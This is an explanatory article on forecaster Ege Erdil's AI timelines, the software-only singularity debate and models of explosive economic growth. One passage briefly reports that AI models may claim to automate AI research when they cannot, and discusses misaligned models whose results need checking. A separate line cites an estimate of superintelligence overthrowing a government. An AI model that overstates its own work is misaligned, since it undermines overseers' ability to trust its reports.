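# Ege Erdil's posts on X on AI timelines and economic growth

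## Who Ege Erdil is and what he has forecast

Ege Erdil is a researcher and forecaster who writes about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do human work, and how that will affect economic growth. He posts on X about both subjects as @EgeErdil2. An AI timeline is a forecast of the year in which AI will reach a given milestone. It is usually stated as a median, meaning that the forecaster thinks an earlier date and a later one equally likely. Erdil's timelines are longer than those of most AI researchers and, by his own estimate, much shorter than those of most other people. He also expects the world economy to grow about ten times faster than it does now once AI has taken over most work, a forecast most economists disagree with.

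Two posts link the X account to Erdil. His colleague Matthew Barnett tagged it in April 2025 when announcing the company they had founded together, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tagged it on 27 November 2026, when an interview with Erdil came out.

Erdil's arguments themselves are in longer works. Erdil (2025), *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, explains his view on timing. It appeared on 26 April 2025 in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviews the arguments for a roughly tenfold acceleration in economic growth and weighs nine objections. Most of the rest comes from long recorded conversations. Erdil and Barnett compare their timelines on Epoch AI's podcast. Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in April 2025 for *AGI is still 30 years away*. Patel (2026), *AI researchers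 debate what we should do next*, brought Erdil together with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects much faster progress. Erdil had already debated the subject with Kokotajlo and the researcher Ajeya Cotra in a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, dated 10 November 2023.

### From Epoch AI to Google DeepMind

Epoch AI's short biography lists Erdil's interests as mathematics, statistics, economics and forecasting, and his work there drew on all four. Besides the growth paper, he was lead author of GATE, a model that links spending on compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) to automation, and automation to growth. He also worked on several projects that tried to measure how fast AI software is becoming more efficient.

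In April 2025 Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett left to start Mechanize, a company in San Francisco. According to its launch announcement, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *You Better Mechanize*, the company would build simulated workplaces where AI systems could practise and take tests, with the aim of fully automating the economy.

A little over a year later, in August 2026, Business Insider reported that Google and Mechanize were discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, citing four people familiar with the talks. Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology rather than buy the company, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*. The deal would be worth at least three times the $500 million valuation at which Mechanize had raised $9.1 million earlier that year.

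The deal was complete by 12 September. 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of a second Business Insider report, adds that Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, since August, that more than a dozen engineers had followed, and that Mechanize would continue under a new chief executive. The $1.5 billion figure comes from the talks, and the summary gives no final price. It also does not name Erdil, but in November Patel introduced him as a researcher at Google DeepMind, so he now works for one of the companies whose progress he forecasts.

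### Four different milestones

Much confusion about Erdil's views comes from treating several milestones as one. For example, the title of Patel's first interview puts AGI 30 years away, but in the interview Erdil gave a date 20 years away, and he was asked about something narrower than AGI.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the least precise of the terms. It usually means an AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, but people set the threshold differently. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of AI that surpasses "almost all humans at almost everything", and people can disagree about what each "almost" allows. Two forecasters who expect the same technological progress can therefore give different dates for AGI.

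A drop-in remote worker is easier to define. It is an AI that can do everything a person working remotely on a computer can do. When Patel asked for a date, Besiroglu replied that it depended on whether the AI had to do all remote tasks or only most of them. Erdil said his own forecast was for all of them: "I'm saying literally everything." An AI that could do nine tenths of remote work would therefore not count, even though it would disrupt many offices. Erdil gave much the same definition on the Epoch AI podcast, where he said the AI would have to manage any job that someone could in principle do remotely, whether or not anyone does it that way today.

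Full automation goes further than automating remote work. It is the point at which AI and robots can do all the work that people do for pay, including nursing, plumbing and picking fruit. Erdil cites an estimate by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, so more than half of wages go to jobs that must be done in person. The essay's own forecast is for "full automation of remote work", and shortening that to "full automation" would overstate it.

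For his last milestone, Erdil asks when gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, or perhaps the world, will grow by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. This test is appealing because official statistics would show whether it had been met. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years. At 5%, output doubles in 14 years. At 30%, roughly the rate that Erdil and others at Epoch AI mean by explosive growth, it doubles in under three. Growth above 5% would therefore be a sign that something unusual had begun, but it would still be far below the explosive rate.

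The milestones also don't have to arrive in a fixed order. Growth could take off before full automation. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) quotes a GATE projection of 12% annual growth when AI does only 40% of tasks. Growth could also lag behind AI's abilities. Barnett expects AI to advance much faster than Erdil does, but he was only 70 to 80% sure that an AI as good as humans at everything, and cheap to run, would push growth past 30% a year.

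### How the dates have moved

The table gives the medians Erdil has stated since late 2023. Where he gave a number of years from the present, the calendar year is an approximate conversion.

| When he gave it | Milestone | Median | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI able to do any job that could be done remotely | about 2063 (40 years) | LessWrong dialogue, as recalled in Erdil and Barnett |
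| Around spring 2025 | The same | about 2055 (30 years) | Erdil and Barnett |
| Around spring 2025 | US, or perhaps world, growth above 5% for a couple of years in a row | about 2060 (35 years) | Erdil and Barnett |
| April 2025 | AI able to do literally all remote work | around 2045 | Patel |
| 26 April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | about 2045 (20 years) | Erdil |
| 27 November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Patel |

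Erdil's forecast has moved earlier, but it is unclear by how much. The last row is the least certain, because the 2040 figure comes from Patel's written introduction, which does not define full automation. If Patel meant remote work only, the forecast has moved by exactly five years since April 2025, from 2045 to 2040. If he meant physical work as well, the shift is larger, because that is a harder milestone than the one Erdil dated to 2045. On both readings, Erdil's median for remote work is now 2040 or earlier, since AI cannot do all paid work without doing all remote work. This inference fails only if Patel meant something looser, such as automating most jobs.

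In the rows for 2025, Erdil gave 30 years in one conversation and 20 in another for what sounds like the same achievement. The two took place at about the same time, since he placed the podcast conversation close to a year and a half after the November 2023 dialogue, which is around when Patel interviewed him. The difference isn't good evidence that he changed his mind, because his median sits within a very wide range of possibilities. The same essay that put the achievement 20 years away also gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten. With that much uncertainty, a round number can easily come out ten years higher or lower depending on how the question is worded. The same caution applies to the five-year difference between 2045 and 2040.

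Erdil did explain why he moved from 40 years to 30. He had been too pessimistic about mathematics, expecting AI to take perhaps twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He gave more weight to having underestimated AI companies' revenue, which mattered more to him than test scores because it shows what customers will pay for AI to do. In 2023 he expected the leading AI companies to take about ten years to reach annual revenues of $30 billion to $100 billion. By the time of the podcast, OpenAI was on course for about $12 billion in 2025, three times its 2024 revenue, and he no longer found its forecast of $100 billion by 2029 implausible.

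Barnett then asked whether Erdil had ever substantially lengthened his timeline. He argued that if every revision shortens it, the next one is predictable, and a forecaster who can predict a revision should make it now. Erdil replied that he was not sure he had revised often enough to show a bias. He did mention that before he knew much about AI, he had guessed it would take perhaps 200 years for growth to reach 30%, so his revision from that guess also shortened his timeline.

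That answer was reasonable in 2025, but it is weaker now that he has moved his date earlier again. Repeated revisions in one direction don't prove that a forecaster is biased. AI may have surprised him several times in the same way, and these surprises are hardly independent, since much of the progress in mathematics and the growth in revenue came from the same improvements in the same models. But the record does give some reason to suspect that he won't stay at 2040.

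### Late automation, then very fast growth

Even after these revisions, Erdil's timelines are much longer than most in his field. In his essay he wrote that most people in AI, and many of his colleagues at Epoch AI, expected AI to automate remote work sooner than he did, often within one to ten years. On the podcast, Erdil and Barnett estimated that Erdil's timelines were about three times as long as Barnett's, and Barnett's perhaps three times as long as Amodei's. In November 2026 Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research during 2027, while Erdil put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software over the next three years at 10 to 20%.

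Erdil looks like an enthusiast compared with economists. Cunningham tabulates more than a dozen published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. The table lists 0.07 percentage points over the next ten years for Daron Acemoglu, about 1.5 points for analysts at Goldman Sachs, and 30 points for GATE, which has Erdil as first author.

Comparing these figures requires care because they assume different amounts of automation. Acemoglu estimates AI's effect over a decade in which firms find it profitable to automate under 5% of tasks. GATE models an economy in which investment in compute leads to the automation of most work. Economists who assume full automation also get much higher growth. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, for example, get about 18% a year in a scenario that reaches full automation within 20 years. Much of the gap between Erdil and Acemoglu therefore comes from disagreement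 about how much work AI will take over, and by when, rather than about growth itself.

Erdil does not treat the model's output as his own forecast either. Cunningham quotes an informal remark in which Erdil said he did not personally predict that US growth would average 30% a year over the next ten years. He wrote that the model gives that result "with some reasonable parameter values", but that his own timelines for such growth were longer. The 35-year median for growth of only 5% also suggests longer timelines.

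Erdil sees his forecasts of a long wait and an eventual boom as consistent, though someone who read only one of them could take him for a sceptic or a believer. He expects AI to create most of its value in ordinary jobs throughout the economy, and the 2025 essay argues that growth will not speed up much until AI has automated a large share of those jobs. On this view, automating so many kinds of work will take a long time.

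## Why he expects full automation to take longer

Erdil first objects that people who expect AI to automate all remote work within a few years are often extrapolating without a suitable trend. They reason that AI has improved so much in the past five years that there can't be much left to do, but no test measures how close AI is to doing every remote job. Labour's share of the American economy can be measured and would change under full automation, but extending that trend puts the date a century or more away. Erdil argues that people are really extrapolating their sense of how impressive the models are, and nobody knows how impressive a model must be before it can do all the work.

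### Two attempts to find a trend

The best substitute Erdil could find was revenue, particularly that of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. He estimated when it would match the total pay of jobs that people can do from home, which is about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, by his figure, about $20 trillion worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion of extra annualised revenue each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

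Erdil cites the dotcom boom as a precedent. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. He calculates that, adjusted for inflation, it doubled at most twice more over the next quarter-century.

The slowdown has not arrived yet. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures of AI capability. This is evidence against Erdil's forecast, but it is not decisive. Internet revenue also grew very fast for ten years before it slowed, and his forecast covers two decades, of which less than two years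 have passed.

The $20 trillion revenue threshold is also open to doubt, because it assumes that AI companies and their suppliers will earn roughly what the workers earned. Todd notes that competition from open-source models tends to push the price of AI below its value. If so, AI could be doing much of the world's remote work while revenue was still far below $20 trillion.

In the April 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu instead counted abilities. Over about ten years, the compute used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In that time, AI had gained roughly three big new abilities: playing complex games, using language well, and abstract reasoning, including coding and mathematics. That is about one for every three orders of magnitude. Besiroglu thought compute might grow by another three or four before data centres, power plants and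 chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. At the same rate, that would be enough for one more big ability. Besiroglu suggested three that AI might still need: coherence over long tasks, acting independently, and a full understanding of images and sound as well as text.

Three abilities are a small sample, and the boundaries between them are a matter of taste. Patel also objected that companies had added reasoning to existing models with a small fraction of the total compute. Besiroglu replied that this looks easy only in hindsight, because a laboratory in 2015 would have lacked the data, the chips and the base model. That is fair, but laboratories now have all three, so the next ability could also be easy to add.

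### Jobs, tasks and Moravec's paradox

Erdil thinks that people with short timelines underestimate how much ordinary jobs involve. His example is the travel agent. Booking hotels and flights, which is what most people would say travel agents do, takes up only a small part of their day, so a program that books flights perfectly would not replace them. Patel suggested that everything else people do on a computer is made up of things like booking a flight. Erdil answered that, in the same sense, everything people do in the world is made up of moving parts of their bodies, and that the hard part is putting the movements together.

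Epoch AI has since tested this on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller attempt at Epoch AI, the models tested had failed every task. Erdil's distinction between tasks and jobs still holds, since an employer can't dismiss someone whose replacement does two thirds of what the work requires, but the gap is closing quickly.

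Erdil's next argument draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are easy for people but hard for machines, while some abstract reasoning is hard for people but easy for machines. Besiroglu explains this by evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, but advanced language is perhaps 100,000 years old and chess is far younger. On this account, machines overtake people first at the things people do badly.

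Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at longer jobs such as writing a research report. The last tasks to be automated should be those where the machine's advantage is smallest. He therefore expects that doing all remote work with AI will at first take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people now doing it provide.

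Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10^21, the equivalent of four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy 10^26 in twenty years, or about ten times the computing power of all human brains. This is one of the ways he arrived at a date around 2045 for full automation.

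Recent hardware growth suggests that date is too late. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate from Erdil's starting figure, it would match all human brains combined in about 2033. This is a rough extrapolation of the kind Erdil distrusts, and growth at that rate would require enormous spending. Stewart (2026), in another issue, estimates that up to nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, but only if they run on cheap models, and Erdil argues that the hardest work will require more expensive ones.

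Another, more basic objection to counting brains is that nobody has to spread AI evenly over the world's jobs. A company could run fewer copies at ten or fifty times human speed, pick the most capable ones, and put them all to work where fast thinking is most valuable, with AI research the obvious choice.

### The software-only singularity

Erdil disagrees most sharply with people who have short timelines about the possibility of a software-only singularity, a rapid rise in AI ability that comes from better algorithms alone, while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. In this scenario, AI would become good enough to do the research that improves AI software, and a company would set many copies to work on it. The copies would find more efficient algorithms, so the same chips could run more copies, or smarter ones, which would find the next improvements sooner, and so on. In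 the version Erdil described in November 2026, the loop runs through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, and produces something like ten years of progress in six months.

The loop doesn't speed up automatically, because easy discoveries come first and each later one takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the extra copies gained from one round of improvements more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next. Otherwise, it settles down or dies away. Besiroglu said the estimates he and Erdil had made for AI and other software were ambiguous on this, even on the generous assumption that research needs only thinking.

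Erdil doubts that assumption too. Testing new ideas in AI takes chips. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, compute for experiments becomes a bottleneck, which limits output however much the other inputs grow. He compares this to an army of a hundred soldiers, which won't get very far even with excellent generals. Besiroglu's evidence is that progress in algorithms has sped up when growth in compute did, that the important discoveries tend to come from labs with many chips, and that many of these discoveries, including the transformer design behind today's language models, were ways to use more hardware effectively.

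Patel reasonably replied that researchers need experiments, not chips, and that better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same hardware. If a company can train the same model with a hundredth of the compute, it can run a hundred times as many trials. Erdil partly answers this in his essay, arguing that many of the most important software improvements seem to work only at large scale, so a laboratory can't find them by running lots of small trials.

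A made-up example shows how much depends on this. The formulas are purely illustrative, and the first is nobody's published estimate. Let L be research labour and C the compute for experiments, both starting at 1. Suppose first that neither can do much to replace the other:

speed of research = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/C)

One can read this as a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. Ten times the labour cuts the thinking time to a tenth but leaves the waiting unchanged, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even unlimited labour would only double the speed. If the inputs substitute more easily, so that speed = √(L×C), ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the speed, and the speed has no upper limit as labour grows.

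| Change from the starting point | Speed if the inputs substitute poorly | Speed if they substitute more easily |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times the labour | just under 2 | 10 |
| Unlimited labour | 2 | no ceiling |
| One thirtieth of the compute | 0.06 | 0.18 |

If the middle column is right, a software-only singularity is impossible. If the right-hand column is right, an AI company needs a hundred times the labour to go ten times as fast. That would be a large increase in human staff, but perhaps not in copies of a program.

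Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how they would fare with one thirtieth of their compute, and by Patel's account they thought they would still make about a third of their usual progress. That is a smaller loss than either column gives. Lowering the weight on compute in the first formula until it fits the researchers' answer raises the ceiling from 2 to about 14.

Erdil does not trust such answers. A single researcher who loses most of their chips can still use everyone else's discoveries, and no one has seen a whole industry lose them. The objection is sensible, but it means he has little evidence either. His critics ask why the current mix of people and chips would happen to be so close to the point where more thinking stops helping. They agree that research would slow down badly if everyone in it thought fifty times more slowly, and find it odd that thinking fifty times faster would barely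 matter. The first formula allows for that asymmetry, but nobody has shown that it describes AI research.

### What the two sides expect

Erdil has never claimed to have refuted the idea. In 2025 he called his arguments "not very strong" and gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. In November 2026 he gave Patel an estimate of 10 to 20% for a slightly different scenario within three years, which is at least as high a probability over a much shorter period.

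Kokotajlo puts the figure above 50%. He agrees that current systems have serious limitations, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something. But he expects AI to take over AI research first, and the limitations to "melt away" as progress accelerates. On this view, Erdil has the order wrong, because the loop can start before AI masters the travel agent's whole job and will then produce an AI that can do it.

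The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, has separate names for the two stages. A superhuman AI researcher can take over AI research, and a "top-expert-dominating AI" can automate all white-collar work, which is close to what Erdil means by automating remote work. The group shortened its timelines sharply in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the change but thought it went slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under one half. Erdil named Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, as disagreeing with him on the same point. Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

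### The evidence of late 2026

Much of this movement followed a single report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace and, more tentatively, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

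In April 2025 Erdil said he was sceptical that AI had sped up AI research very much. That doubt is hard to maintain now, though the size of the effect is less certain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and 1.4 times with other companies' models included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this includes the analysis of bottlenecks, the question that divides Erdil from Kokotajlo, so outsiders can't see the reasons for METR's conclusion on it.

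A doubling also makes the dispute hard to settle, because both columns of the table can produce it. It is the most that AI can ever achieve if the inputs substitute poorly, but an early stage if they substitute more easily. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it is an early stage. Better models come from both algorithms and training compute, so if AI doubled overall progress, algorithms must be improving two to three times faster. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, as in the √(L×C) case, so researchers must have become four to nine times more productive. Allowing for discoveries getting harder brings the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

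The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's calculation assumes easy substitution. If the staff are instead right about the twelve, the first formula makes research 1.8 times as fast, and the second makes it 3.5 times as fast. Cotra's range for algorithms, two to three times, falls between them. So the figures count against a ceiling as low as 2, but they are compatible with a ceiling of 5 or 10, which would still stop the loop well before it reached ten years of progress in six months.

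Epoch AI's test in October supports Erdil more clearly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the best of them achieved 15% of the human method's gain. This supports Erdil's claim that research is much more than coding, though the test covered only one technique and companies have stronger unreleased models. The result is also consistent with METR's, because AI can make researchers much faster while people still choose what to try, but Kokotajlo's loop has to run without them.

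Erdil and Kokotajlo also discussed whether misalignment, where an AI pursues something other than what its makers intended, might itself slow automation. A laboratory that hands its research to misaligned models can't take their results on trust, and checking them uses up the human time that automation was meant to save. Owen and Bye's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", illustrates the problem. How much misalignment slows automation depends on whether other AI systems can do the checking, and on whether companies under pressure to move fast check at all.

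### Flights and video games

Erdil has made two predictions specific enough to check. In April 2025 he said that AI could not book a flight properly but would probably be able to by the end of the year. He didn't say how reliably, so the prediction is hard to score strictly. The outcome matters little to his argument, because he offered flight booking as an example of a skill that AI would gain soon and that would change very little.

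More importantly, he said in the same interview that AI still seemed very far from being able to pick up and play an arbitrary new game from Steam, the online games shop. He mentioned a version of Claude that could explain how to get through a cave in *Pokémon Red* but got stuck there for 48 hours when playing. Besiroglu said that if an AI finished an unfamiliar game with no guides to learn from, it would substantially change his mind about how close AI was to general competence.

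By November 2026 Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam during 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Progress on games has been quick. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of attempts at its basic difficulty. *Slay the Spire* is well known and there is plenty of advice about it online, so it isn't the test Besiroglu had in mind. But if Erdil is right about 2027, AI will pass that test about two years after he called it very far off, and thirteen years before his median date for full automation.

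## Why he expects very fast growth after automation

Erdil expects very fast growth after automation because investment could then increase the supply of labour. Today a country can invest its income in more machines, buildings and computers, but its workforce grows only as fast as its population. Companies can hire workers away from each other, but that doesn't increase the total. If AI could do people's jobs, labour would go from being the slowest-growing input to growing as fast as companies could build chips to run the AI.

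### How growth feeds on itself

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that if a country doubled all its workers, machines and buildings, its output should roughly double, since the new half could copy what the old half does. New ideas would raise output further, because a larger economy can pay for more research and gains more from each result. A better design costs the same to invent whether ten factories use it or ten thousand. Output therefore more than doubles, and the extra can be invested in a still larger increase in workers and machines, so growth speeds up.

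How much ideas add depends on how quickly they get harder to find. The paper's basic formula is

output = A × K^β

K stands for everything that investment can increase, which now includes AI workers, and A is productivity, or how much the economy produces from the same inputs. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. β is lower if production also depends on something that can't be increased, such as land. Using estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how fast research gets harder, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates as long as β is above about 0.68, because ideas add the other 0.32 needed to reach 1. With β at 1, the total is 1.32, so doubling every input would eventually multiply output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5.

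Erdil and Besiroglu think the same loop made growth accelerate for most of history. Better technology fed more people, who invented more technology. In their view, the acceleration stopped in the 20th century, when population growth slowed in richer countries, and AI workers would start it again. Others attribute more of the historical growth to institutions and culture. Erdil and Besiroglu treat these explanations as corrections to their own, but concede that anyone convinced by them should be less confident that more workers would mean faster growth.

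### Growth without new ideas

The paper then drops new ideas altogether and asks how fast AI workers could multiply. In a simple model fitted to the American economy, growth passes 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. At 2023 chip prices, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of matching one human brain at about $15,000, assuming 10^15 operations per second. The economy would then have to invest 20% of its output, a normal rate for a Western country.

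That result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, another respectable estimate, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The calculation also leaves out depreciation. If chips and machines lost 30% of their value each year, the necessary investment rate would double to 40%, which only some East Asian countries have reached. Robots would add to the cost. But chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate even the $150,000 worker would cost less than $10,000 after ten years. Erdil's long timelines therefore strengthen his growth forecast, because the later AI can do everyone's work, the cheaper each AI worker will be.

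Growth could be explosive even if people kept some of the work. If AI does 90% of tasks at negligible cost, the people who used to do them can move to the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers. The abundance of what AI produces raises output again, by an amount that depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. At a low elasticity of one third, this second increase is about threefold, and output rises 32-fold in all.

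| Share of tasks left to people | Output multiplied by (elasticity about 0.7) | Output multiplied by (elasticity one third) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000 | 89 |
| 10% | 3,200 | 32 |
| 25% | 128 | 8 |

The increase happens only once, so the growth rate depends on how long it takes. A 32-fold rise means growth of 41% a year if it takes ten years, or 12% if it takes thirty. Erdil and Besiroglu think this argument is shakier than the others because it assumes almost unlimited AI labour. If AI brought only nine times as much labour to each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

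### Regulation, bottlenecks and slow automation

Erdil and Besiroglu judge five of the nine objections the paper considers "unlikely" (a 10 to 33% chance) to block explosive growth, and the other four "very unlikely" (1 to 10%). Regulation is in the first group. They expect attempts to control AI to resemble nuclear arms control, with governments cooperating imperfectly because each has so much to gain from the technology. They also cite England, which banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers between the 1780s and the 1840s but failed to stop smugglers from getting machines and blueprints out.

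England's failure shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries, but it is weaker evidence about countries that limit their own use of it. A law that requires a human judge or doctor would leave those tasks to people without any need for worldwide surveillance.

Bottlenecks in production are also "unlikely" to be decisive. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Even with no gain in efficiency, that leaves room for output to grow a hundredfold, which would take about seventeen and a half years at 30% growth. It is harder to say how fast factories can be built. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so the world would need to grow twice as fast as China did at its peak. Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimated from history a 40% chance that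 some new bottleneck would appear before growth sped up tenfold, and they lowered that estimate after looking at the specific candidates.

The objection that automation will be slow is the most awkward for Erdil, because he makes much of the case for it himself. If travel agents' jobs are harder to automate than they look, and physical work is harder still, the gains will arrive gradually. The paper gives the example of a 10,000-fold increase in output spread over 80 years, or only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation. Over 35 years, the same increase averages 30% a year. They add that growth would be fastest near the end, since automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Very fast growth could therefore still come after a long wait, provided that AI eventually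 does nearly everything.

Nine individually weak objections could together make explosive growth unlikely. If the five "unlikely" ones each had a 20% chance of blocking it, the other four each had a 5% chance, and all were independent, there would be only a 27% chance that none of them blocked it. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth more likely than that, "about as likely as not" this century if AGI arrives. They argue that the objections tend to hold or fail together, because AI clever enough to get round one bottleneck could probably get round others. That is reasonable, but their even odds then depend on how closely the objections are linked, and they don't estimate this.

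### What GATE adds

In *GATE* (2025), Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues turned much of this reasoning into a simulation with three parts. In the first, spending on chips and research increases the supply of computing power, with better algorithms counted as extra computing power. In the second, the computing power used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the computing power used to run the models determines how many digital workers do them. In the third, people, digital workers and capital produce output, part of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

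The model's main result is growth of two to twenty times the recent 3% a year while automation is under way. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which introduced the model, warns against treating such numbers as precise predictions. The model leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster. It also assumes that software can do physical work without robots and that training data never runs short, which makes automation too easy. Most importantly, it assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate any task, so it can't help settle whether full automation will happen.

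The model's starting point is also far from reality. In its default scenario, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which startled the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model. Growth is that fast partly because the planner immediately spends enormous sums on AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the best level of investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, fifty times the commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Epoch AI's researchers concluded that the world might be investing far too little in AI, and that explosive growth might occur in more scenarios than they had thought.

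That conclusion is possible, since the planner counts benefits to everyone and real companies count only their own profits. But investors would also spend far less than the model's $25 trillion if the model overestimates the payoff, so the gap doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Ordinary work or research

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett argue that automating work across the economy will create more value than automating research, which many people in AI expect to drive the boom. American output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research about the same, so research explains roughly a fifth. About half came from giving workers more capital. The country also spends around twenty times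 as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary jobs should be worth more.

Erdil and Barnett also think research is too varied to be automated first. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. In their view, an AI able to handle laboratory equipment, run long projects and work with colleagues could do most other jobs too, so people would see several waves of job losses before growth took off.

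*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the essay's claim "big-if-true" because so many people expect an intelligence explosion first and an industrial boom afterwards. The historical figures don't rule out that order. They measure what research contributed when researchers were scarce and expensive, and a millionfold increase in research effort might contribute far more than a fifth. The figures also pose a problem for Erdil's earlier paper, whose 0.68 threshold relies on Bloom's estimates. Those estimates attribute all productivity growth to research, an assumption the 2025 essay calls "unsupported". If research explains only half of productivity growth, the boost from ideas could be half as large, unless other sources such as learning on the job also grow with the economy, as Erdil and Barnett think they do.

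The essay helps explain how Erdil can doubt a software-only singularity and still expect explosive growth. It cites an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing and argues that a similar figure for AI research would stop a software-only singularity before efficiency had improved tenfold. The same elasticity gives gains in the thousands when AI automates 90% of the economy, because much less stays scarce. If compute makes up half of what research needs and its supply is fixed, unlimited thinking can speed research up only about fivefold. Under broad automation, investment can also buy more chips.

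### What would happen to wages

In the same framework, partial automation could raise wages a great deal. If AI did 90% of tasks almost for free, nearly all income would go to the people doing the other 10%, because goods in near-unlimited supply cost almost nothing. Average wages would then rise about as much as output. This assumes that displaced workers, such as accountants, can do whatever work remains. If many can't, a few people will earn very high wages while others lose their jobs.

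Once AI can do the remaining tasks too, employers have no reason to pay a person more than the AI would cost. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cost at about $15,000 a year at 2023 chip prices, and below $1,000 after ten more years of falling prices. Strong demand for chips could keep prices up and protect wages for longer, but the number of AI workers would then grow more slowly, and so would the economy. People might still earn more in jobs where customers want a human.

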